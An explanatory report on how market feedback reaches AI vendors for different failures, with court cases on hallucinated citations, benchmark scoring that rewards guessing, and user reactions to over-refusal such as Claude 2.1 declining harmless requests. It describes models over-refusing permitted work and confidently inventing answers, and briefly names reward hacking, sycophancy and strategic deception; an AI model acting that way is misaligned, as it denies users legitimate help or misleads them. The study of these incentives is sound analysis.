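# How often AI failures occur, who notices them and whether they are traced to a vendor: which failures market feedback reaches

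## How a failure becomes a cost to the vendor

Vendors are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that develop large AI models and sell access to them. Some of their customers use the model for themselves. Others are deployers, meaning businesses or professionals who use the model to serve somebody else, such as a bank with an automated help desk or an accountant with a drafting tool. When a model fails, the vendor can lose money because customers leave, demand refunds, complain in public or sue. Market feedback means the effects, good or bad, that a product's behavior has on its vendor's sales, reputation, refunds and legal costs.

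This feedback pushes vendors to fix many products. Whether it does so for a particular kind of AI failure depends on that failure's exposure, meaning how strongly market feedback penalises it. Six kinds of failure serve as cases here. Hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Reward hacking is satisfying the check that grades a piece of work without doing the work people wanted. Misuse uplift is the added ability to do harm that a malicious person gains from having the model. Strategic deception is a model misleading people to pursue an aim they did not give it.

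### From the faulty output to the accounts

In an invented example, an accountant uses a vendor's model to summarise a client's lease. The summary gives the notice period as three months, but it is six. The client gives notice too late and pays three months' extra rent. This mistake becomes a cost to the vendor only if someone notices it and blames the vendor, and the vendor then loses something as a result.

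The frequency of such mistakes is the share of uses in which they occur. Their visibility is the chance that someone affected by the failure recognises it as a failure. The client may pay the rent, supposing that the lease always required it. The delay is the time between the failure and the moment someone notices its harm. If the client does object, it will be when the landlord's bill arrives, perhaps two years after the accountant ran the summary.

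Attributability is the chance that people correctly trace a noticed harm to the vendor whose model caused it. The client will blame the accountant. The accountant may blame a trainee, or may remember using a program for the summary without knowing whose model it used. The vendor stands to lose something only if someone traces the harm back to it, and even then it may lose just one subscription, worth much less than three months' rent.

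Weakness at any step in this chain protects the vendor from the cost of a failure. If everyone notices a failure but blames someone else, the vendor loses as little as if nobody had noticed it.

### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson proposed the basic classification in 1970, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) illustrates it with everyday purchases. Clothes are a search good because shoppers can judge them by inspection before buying. Wine is an experience good because buyers can judge its quality only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, since the driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

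An AI model has features of search, experience and credence goods. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, point out that a user can usually observe a model's price, speed and interface, but its reliability may stay hidden even after use, because a fluent answer can contain invented citations and a program can fail only in rare conditions. It therefore makes more sense to apply the labels to individual failures than to the whole product, and the right label also depends on who is checking the output. A property lawyer would catch the wrong notice period in a lease summary on a first reading, so the summary is at worst an experience good for the lawyer. It remains a credence good for the tenant until the bill comes and reveals the error.

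Users learn slowly about rare failures, even ones they can recognise. Suppose a model makes some dangerous mistake once in 100,000 uses. The chance of meeting it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n, which reaches 95% at about 300,000 uses. Someone who consults the model fifty times a day would take more than sixteen years to use it that many times. If the vendor's customers together use the model 100 million times a month, it makes about a thousand of these mistakes every month, scattered among people who each see one at most.

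Comparing two products is also hard, even when failures are much more common. If one product fails in 1% of uses and its rival in 2%, a user needs about 2,300 uses of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. At twenty uses of each a day, that takes nearly four months of careful record-keeping. If the user recognises only half of the failures, the observed rates fall to 0.5% and 1%, and the number of uses needed roughly doubles, to about 4,700 of each product.

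Few people keep such records, and an experiment suggests they would not learn much from looser impressions. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make thirty decisions each about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The researchers designed the good systems to be right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. They called the bad ones lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 work on markets where buyers cannot see quality. In such a market, buyers will pay only for average quality, which drives out sellers whose good products cost more to make, and the average then falls further.

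Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. After every decision, participants learned whether the answer had been right. Those who saw no information about quality still delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and their estimates of the share of lemons did not significantly improve over the thirty rounds. A gap between 90% and 15% is much larger than the gap between 1% and 2% in the arithmetic above, and the feedback was immediate and certain, which feedback seldom is in practice.

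Labels helped more than experience did. Other groups saw an imperfect accuracy rating for each system, with a third of the lemons also rated highly. A correct answer paid 30 coins, and the ratings raised earnings per block of ten decisions by about 36 coins with three lemons in the pool and about 24 with six. With nine lemons there was no clear gain. Another group faced nine lemons but could identify the one good system with certainty, and they still handed over only 58% of their decisions.

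Erlei and colleagues renewed the pool after every decision, so nobody could go back to a system that had done well or avoid one that had done badly. The experiment therefore measured how people learn about a market as a whole, which limits what it can show about vendors. Real customers deal with a handful of named companies and can talk to each other.

### When reputation is enough

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest. They imagined a seller who promises high quality to buyers who cannot check it before they pay, with no court to enforce the promise. The seller can ship the cheapest version at the high price and keep the difference. They also assumed, in the buyers' favor, that everyone knows which firm made what, that news travels at no cost and that nobody forgets.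 A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all its later sales of anything whose quality buyers cannot check first.

Even under these conditions the firm will cheat if its price only just covers its costs, because future sales that earn no profit are no loss. It keeps its promise only when

present value of the future profits it would lose > one-time gain from cheating.

High quality must therefore sell at a premium. The premium is what the firm stands to lose.

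This argument depends on its assumptions about buyers. Klein and Leffler noted that if buyers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. This attributability problem suggests that a mistake the public blames on "AI" in general costs the vendor at fault little more than it costs its rivals. They also noted that if news spreads poorly, or if new, uninformed customers keep arriving, the gain from cheating grows, and so does the necessary premium.

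Time is the other difficulty. In markets where buyers cannot see quality beforehand, sellers can cut it and profit until buyers catch on, as Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, put the problem. An earlier version of that article, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, has the algebra. Let c(q) be the cost of making quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality anyone can sell, p(q) the price of quality q, and r the interest rate over one period. A firm that stays honest for ever earns p(q) − c(q) each period, worth (1 + r)/r times that amount today. A firm that cheats once and leaves the market earns p(q) − c(q₀). Honesty pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and competition from new firms keeps the price from rising further, which gives

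p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

The premium is the interest rate r times the cost that the firm would save by cheating. When buyers discover quality after one short period, the premium is tiny. If discovery takes n periods, the multiplier r becomes (1 + r)ⁿ − 1. If buyers have only a probability v of observing quality in any period, the multiplier becomes r/v. Shapiro's example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase was a safety feature.

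In an invented example with an interest rate of 1% a month, a premium of 1% of the cost saved by cutting quality is enough to keep the firm honest if buyers discover the cut after one month. The premium has to be 43% if discovery takes three years, and 20% if buyers have a 5% chance of observing quality in any given month. Customers who cannot see what they are paying for are unlikely to pay such premiums for long. Frequent use lowers the premium needed. People consult a chatbot daily, so a fault they see at once affects the vendor very quickly, sooner than a fault in a washing machine would.

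Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputations can work only imperfectly because they reward quality with a lag. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that even when consumers judge quality imperfectly after consumption, firms with better products end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. This mechanism can work when buyers judge poorly, as long as their errors are random and not biased in one direction. But it depends on worse products leaving more customers dissatisfied, and a user who is pleased with a false answer stays and recommends the product.

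### When a lawsuit is enough

A company may have to pay damages for harm even if it loses no customers over it. But *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of goods, partly because firms whose products harm consumers may lose sales anyway. That reasoning fits widely sold goods that injure their own buyers in ways the buyers can see. It applies poorly when the injured person had no part in the sale.

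The economist Steven Shavell had earlier explained why liability can fall short too. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an essay that appeared in a law journal in 1984, named two reasons that bear directly on large or hidden harms: the party at fault may be unable to pay in full, and it may never face a suit. A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned this into a short calculation. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

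x + p(x)h.

The firm itself, though, looks only at what it expects to pay. With assets y and a probability q that anyone sues, it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

The last term means that the firm pays for the harm or pays everything it owns, whichever is less. If a company has $1 billion of assets, and its product might do $10 billion of harm with a one in ten chance of a suit following, it will take the care appropriate to a harm of $100 million, a hundredth of the real figure. Shavell expected q to be low in some fields, particularly health and environmental risks, because victims may find the harm hard to trace to its source, or the harm may be so widely dispersed that nobody brings a case. q reflects two of the four measures, visibility and attributability, since a person who has not noticed an injury, or does not know who caused it, will not sue.

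Shavell showed that direct regulation of safety does better than liability if q or y is low enough. But in the same analysis, the regulator knows less than the firm about the risk the firm creates, which weakens regulation.

### Applying the theory to AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied these arguments to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they worked at OpenAI. They observed that market forces, liability law and regulation give companies in most industries reason to make safe products. AI companies have the same incentives, but weaker ones.

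They first argue that consumers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine-learning system any more easily than that of aviation software, so they cannot adjust what they are willing to pay to reflect it. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan when a failure might be irreversible. The companies may not know how safe their products are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident developer may therefore release a risky system in good faith.

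They also stressed harm to people other than the buyer. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the car's buyers. A biased pretrial assessment tool is more likely to hurt defendants than the court that bought it. Other harms, such as declining trust in online sources, are so diffuse that no single company could be held responsible for them. And if a catastrophe would cost more than a company could pay, the company has reason to give it too little weight, which is Shavell's point about assets.

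Askell and colleagues argue that competition then makes the problem worse. A company that cuts safety spending to move faster improves its position, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Drug companies also gain by being early, but in the same account they do not race to the bottom in this way because regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

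This argument was theoretical and included no measurements of what AI failures cost anyone. Its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this, and they conceded that being first may bring no advantage. They also assumed that consumers are poorly informed about AI in general. Consumer information about products in daily use seems more uneven, since customers know whether a chatbot answers their question but are poorly informed about whether the answer is right.

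Zhang and colleagues built a formal economic model around that unevenness. Two companies compete, and each chooses between a cheap, fast AI system and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. A company that chooses reliability can pay for an honest certificate to prove it, but only a fraction λ of users understand the certificate. Write v for the value of the extra reliability to a user (in this paragraph and the next, v is not visibility) and ℓ for the annoyance of the slower system. The average advantage that buyers perceive is

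λv − ℓ.

All users notice that the better system is slower, but only some can tell that it is more reliable. Suppose it saves a user $10 a month in errors, the slowness costs the user $3 a month, and a fifth of users can read the certificate. The system is then worth $7 a month more to each user than the other one, before counting its extra cost, but buyers on average value it at $1 a month less. If spending more on certification would not increase the share of users who can read the certificate, the company would be worse off offering the better system even if developing it cost nothing.

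Zhang and colleagues call the general case a quality trap. Over a certain range of development costs, both companies sell the unreliable system, although total welfare would be higher if one of them switched to a reliable one. More competition need not help, since the companies may compete harder on speed and price, which users can see. In their analysis, liability helps because it raises the cost of selling unreliable AI whether or not users understand that it is unreliable, but they grant that some AI harms are hard to trace to a particular provider.

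The trap is a theoretical possibility. The economic model covers two firms in a single period and contains no data on how many real users can interpret an evaluation report. Zhang and colleagues observe that where users cannot diagnose errors, reputation forms slowly and noisily, so learning from repeated use does not by itself solve the problem.

### A rough account in numbers

The steps from faulty output to financial loss fit into a single line of bookkeeping. The formula is this report's own simplification and comes from none of the works above:

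monthly penalty = N × f × v × a × l × exp(−rL)

N is the number of uses per month and f is the frequency of the failure, so N × f is the number of failures per month. Visibility is again v, a is attributability, and l is the vendor's average loss from each failure that someone notices and traces to the vendor. L is the delay in years, and r is the yearly rate at which the vendor discounts future losses. The last factor, exp(−rL), equals 1 when there is no delay and shrinks as the delay grows, because a company cares less about later losses.

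The first example is a small, common error, with invented figures. Customers use a model 100 million times a month, and it gives a slightly wrong answer 1% of the time, or a million times. Each error does $0.10 of harm, mostly in wasted time, for a total of $100,000. Users notice half of the errors (v = 0.5) and correctly blame the vendor for 90% of those (a = 0.9), which leaves 450,000 traced failures. If each traced failure costs the vendor $0.05 in lost business, and there is no delay, the penalty is $22,500 a month, a little under a quarter of the harm.

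Another invented example is a rare and serious failure. Once a month the model contributes to an event that does $10 million of harm. The chance that anyone recognises the model's part in it is 0.2, and the chance that they then trace it to the right vendor is 0.1. A traced event costs the vendor $1 million three years later, and the vendor discounts the future at 30% a year. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million × exp(−0.9), or about $8,100 a month, which is less than 0.1% of the harm.

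A vendor that spent on safety in proportion to these penalties would spend nearly three times as much on preventing the small error as on preventing the serious one, which does a hundred times the damage.

The 30% discount rate is high, but lowering it to 10% raises the second penalty only to about $14,800. Visibility and attributability matter far more, since together they cut the vendor's expected loss by a factor of 50. Even if everyone noticed the event and blamed the right company, the penalty would be only about $407,000, or 4% of the harm, because the vendor loses so much less per event than the victims do.

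The figure most open to dispute is therefore l, which is also the crudest part of the formula. Treating l as a fixed average is reasonable for a million small errors, but a single disaster could become a public scandal and drive away customers who had never encountered the fault, much as every buyer deserts the cheat in Klein and Leffler's account. If a traced event cost the vendor $1 billion, the penalty in the second example would be about $8.1 million a month, which is most of the harm. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, but an event large enough to make the news is likely to attract investigators who can trace it. Other factors could make the penalty smaller, since a small company cannot lose $1 billion it does not have, and evidence can disappear during a long delay.

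## Hallucination, a frequent error that is often blamed on someone other than the vendor

Courts keep unusually good records of what happens after a model hallucinates. The false statement is in a public filing, the other side has a strong reason to attack it, and a judge records who did what. Court cases are therefore a favorable test of whether the consequences of a hallucination reach the vendor.

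### Invented cases in court

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim as too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response that relied on court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, who wrote it, had got them from ChatGPT. According to the judge, Castel (2023), Avianca's lawyers reported on March 15 that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They handed over excerpts of fictitious decisions and admitted the truth only on May 25.

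Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions and failed to find it, but he put it before the court anyway. He testified that he had assumed ChatGPT could not invent a case. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, had read it only for style. When Schwartz later asked ChatGPT whether the decision was real, the answer was that it "does indeed exist". Although the two lawyers were best placed to catch the error, it was found within two weeks by their opponent, who had a reason to look.

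Castel jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make lawyers responsible for checking what they file. OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid nothing, although everyone involved knew by then that its product had generated the decisions. In the penalty formula, visibility and attributability were both close to 1, but any loss to OpenAI could come only from bad publicity.

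Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such rulings in 2025. His public database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two-thirds of those listed in October were American, based on figures in Vaquill (2026). Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves. The person who used the model therefore often bears the consequences alone.

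Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts only failures that somebody noticed. It includes a ruling only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions at his discretion. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared an earlier count of about 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023, or one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because some false citations go unnoticed. It would be higher still among filings that people wrote with AI, but nobody knows how many of those there are.

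The people who notice fake citations are usually opponents or judges. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer discovered that the borrower's brief cited six nonexistent cases. The borrower's side blamed formatting errors and then cited more, bringing the total to 23 fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a different New York judge, who found five fake cases in a motion, had to research the law on attorney misconduct instead of settling a routine procedural matter.

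The lawyer usually pays, and the amounts vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported a fine of $1,000 and a compulsory three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. At the top of the range, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) mentions an order of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Fines also do not restore the time that opponents and courts lose.

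Hallucinated case citations are rarely traced to a vendor. Stanford CIS (2025) reviewed the court orders in 114 American cases involving lawyers to identify who had filed the citations and which firm they worked for. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) found that nobody had identified the model in most incidents up to December 2025, so a similar review of vendors would have had gaps.

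The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If Charlotin is right, vendors have reduced an error that embarrassed them in public, even though the courts never penalized them for it. But the latest figures may rise as older rulings reach the database, and some errors may have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

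### When a company answers for its chatbot

When a business offers its customers a chatbot, the business, like the lawyer, is blamed for the chatbot's errors. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the reply, Moffatt could fly first and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630 Canadian dollars, applied for the refund within a week and spent the following months arguing by email. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

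The airline still did not pay, and the dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers have no duty to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

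Moffatt found out about the error by claiming the refund that the chatbot had promised. The decision never mentions the chatbot's maker, and Rivers noted that Air Canada had given no information about what kind of system it was. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the system may well have been an older and simpler one. The case is therefore stronger evidence about who is held responsible for a chatbot than about hallucination by language models. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported in July 2026 that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies. This gives deployers a reason to care about accuracy, but it does not show how much they press vendors to improve it.

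### How often models are wrong, and who can tell

Published error rates range from about 4% to about 50%, mainly because the tests measure different things. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which four AI assistants answered 100 questions about the news, drawing on BBC articles where they could. BBC journalists judged that 51% of the answers had significant problems, and that 19% of the answers citing the BBC introduced factual errors. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported a larger test of about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of them, serious sourcing faults in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The models in both tests are now well out of date, and the journalists counted faults such as missing context as well as falsehoods.

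Legal research tools do somewhat better than the assistants in the first BBC test, though on a different task. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of such tools at 17% to 33%. The model is less likely to invent a case when it has real documents to work from, but it can still misread them.

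The lowest figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Voss reports that an unreleased Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November 2026, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in 2025, it defined the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. By that definition, a model with a rate of 4.2% that answered half of the questions correctly would give false answers to about 2% of all the questions.

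Users notice some kinds of hallucination more easily than others. Anyone with a search engine can discover that a cited case does not exist. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case that does not support the point it is cited for is much harder to catch, because it will pass a database search and may even concern the right area of law. Only someone who reads the decision will notice the error. *Why do AI models hallucinate* (Cole, 2026) describes a 2026 audit of research modes, in which a model searches for several minutes and returns a report with sources. For the best models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Vendors have improved most at providing working links, which a user can check with one click.

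An easily checked error stays hidden if nobody has a reason to check it. Scientific papers have no opposing counsel to look for false citations. Nature (2026) called the number of hallucinated citations in published research difficult to discern, although any reader could look one up, and its news team needed a company with citation-checking software to examine more than 4,000 publications. A plausible answer is also unlikely to arouse suspicion. In experiments that the psychologist Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in January 2025, people read a model's explanation and then estimated whether its answer was right. They were generally too trusting, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

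### What customers do after an error

Customers who notice a failure can be unforgiving. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A bad experience could be a false answer, but also a misunderstood question or no way to reach a human. People may also act differently from how they say they will.

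Gartner also found that, in their most recent dealings with customer service, people were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. A customer let down by a bank's chatbot can take the same question to ChatGPT or Gemini. The bank's chatbot may run on a model from the same vendor, in which case the vendor gains a user when the customer loses trust in the bank.

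*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two colleagues had 590 people in 15 European countries read a scenario where an AI shopping assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information. Those who read the false version scored an average of 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had violated their expectations, against 2.18 for the accurate version. People who felt more let down became more skeptical, thought the assistant less competent and trusted it less. Lower trust went with weaker intentions to use the assistant again or buy the product, and greater readiness to warn others. Once the researchers accounted for the change in trust, the false answer had no significant direct effect on those intentions.

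The participants evidently recognised the false answer as a failure, so the experiment provides evidence about people who have noticed an error, but little about how many people would notice one. It also measured what volunteers recruited online intended to do in an imagined shop. Interviews from the same project suggest that an apology would not repair the damage, because consumers who had met such errors wanted the underlying fault fixed.

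### How a deployer's losses reach the vendor

If deployers lose money through a model's mistakes, they should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much of that willingness to pay reaches the vendor. The paper considers competing firms in one industry that all buy access to one provider's model, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots.

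The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much further training to do, and finally compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. The provider does not fully control how firms train and deploy the model, which makes it hard to hold the provider directly responsible. Tsoy therefore assumes that if a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveler unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, only the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

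Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the amount of safety data that the provider trains on and k is the amount that the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data carry over to the firm's own task, and β reflects how quickly training reduces accidents. The constant b is the part of the cost that training can reduce, and a is the rest. More training always helps, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

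A safer model saves each firm money, and the provider can collect part of the saving through the access fee. Its share depends on its bargaining power, φ, a number between 0 and 1. So even a provider with no legal liability and no reputation at risk has a reason to invest in safety. But it pays the full cost of training and collects only part of the benefit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone and won't pay for a benefit that goes to all of them.

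The shortfall can be large. Suppose firms pay by subscription, φ and ρ are both one half, and the firms also do some training of their own. The provider then does φ^(1/(1−ρ)), or a quarter, of the training that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The chatbots end up just as safe because each firm makes up the difference, but every firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

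If the firms leave all the training to the provider, the provider alone decides the level of safety, which may be above or below the best level for the industry. Competition pushes the level up because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so firms value safety more than their combined profits would justify.

Tsoy also considered what happens if the provider becomes liable. If existing liability moves from the firms to the provider, the provider charges higher fees to cover it and nothing else changes. Entirely new liability raises investment in safety if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. If training cannot, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable and leaves less to invest.

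The analysis covers lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, which describes ordinary hallucinations fairly well. It leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the firms know how safe the provider's model is when they negotiate, which is more doubtful because small differences in error rates are hard to detect. Errors that customers never notice cost the deployer nothing, so it has no reason to bargain over them.

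### Rewards for guessing

Many buyers rely on benchmark scores to make up for what they don't know. In September 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argued, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that the usual way of scoring benchmarks makes hallucination worse. They traced the errors first to the way models initially learn from text. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never has no way to work it out. The model could still say that it does not know, but they argued that it learns to guess instead, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

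Their remedy was to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A buyer who ranked the models by accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

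Vendors and testers have since moved some way toward rewarding models that decline to answer rather than guess. The overall AA-Omniscience score deducts points for wrong answers and none for declining. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites another of OpenAI's tests, in which the company's o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised a figure of 9% on the same test, presumably because it expected customers to care about the difference.

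Users may not care enough about hallucinations to accept frequent refusals instead. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in September 2025 that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave. Hetzscholdt argues that developers also tolerate guessing because a refusal is visible and draws criticism, while a made-up answer looks like success.

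Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and its user notices one false answer in five. If the model guesses, the user notices a failure 14% of the time. If it says "I don't know", the user notices every time. Suppose also that an "I don't know" does the vendor one unit of damage and a false answer that the user catches does five. Guessing then does less damage on average, 0.7 units against 1. If the user catches half of the false answers, guessing does 1.75 units of damage, and abstaining is better for the vendor. A vendor that sells mainly to people who check their answers, as Avianca's lawyers did, therefore has a commercial reason to train its model to admit ignorance, while a vendor whose users are more like Schwartz does better if its model guesses.

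## Refusal, a failure that the paying user sees at once

Anyone who reads "I can't help with that" knows immediately that the product has not done the job, whereas a false answer can pass for a good one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal with the question of how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. A model that has learned to decline violent requests may also decline this one because it contains the word "kill".

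The visibility of an over-refusal is therefore close to 1, and the user notices it immediately. Attributability is also close to 1 for people who use the vendor's own app, and for deployers, who know whose model they pay for. A dissatisfied user can paste the same question into a rival chatbot within a minute. If the rival gives a useful answer, the user has learned more about the two products than they would learn about the products' hallucination rates in weeks of ordinary use.

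### How users react to a refusal

Outsiders cannot easily measure the harm refusals do, because only the vendor can change how often its model refuses. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation in public logs of real conversations to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content of the request.

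The logs covered 15 models, some with two groups of users, and yielded 13 precise estimates. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was 9.8 points. Simply comparing users who were refused with those who were not would have exaggerated some of these effects, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. For one model, that comparison gave a drop of 21 points instead of 3.

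Kireyev looked only at requests with at least a slight sign of risk, so some of the refusals were presumably justified. Leaving a conversation is also a much smaller step than canceling a subscription, and some users stay to argue. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

The closest thing to data on switching comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Kireyev cites a 2025 analysis by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes, in which a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the requests, but the gap is very large.

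Users mind a refusal somewhat less when it is explained. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised the average satisfaction rating for occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. People who received these explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals, even though the experiment's other answers included hallucinations. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a vendor whose users rarely check answers does better with a model that guesses.

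### From Claude 2.1 to Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on November 21, 2023. SiliconANGLE's coverage (2023) focused on how much text the model could take in at once, but customers and users soon reported that it refused harmless requests. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the technical document for the next generation of models, gives the example of a request for help with a science fiction novel. Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds, while Claude 3 Opus outlined a structure for the book.

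Anthropic collected prompts that Claude 2.1 had needlessly refused and turned them into a test. It graded the replies by having another model judge them and by searching for typical refusal phrases. It also used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to check that its new models answered harmless requests and still refused toxic ones. Anthropic said that the prompts Claude 2.1 had refused allowed it to make "targeted improvements", but did not specify what it had changed in training.

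Claude 3 came out in March 2024. On XSTest, a public set of about 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% and Claude 3 Opus refused 9%. TechYes described a chart from the launch that showed refusal rates of around 25% for Claude 2.1 and near or below 10% for the Claude 3 models. Neither test measures how often ordinary users met a refusal, and XSTest consists of prompts that are likely to confuse a model.

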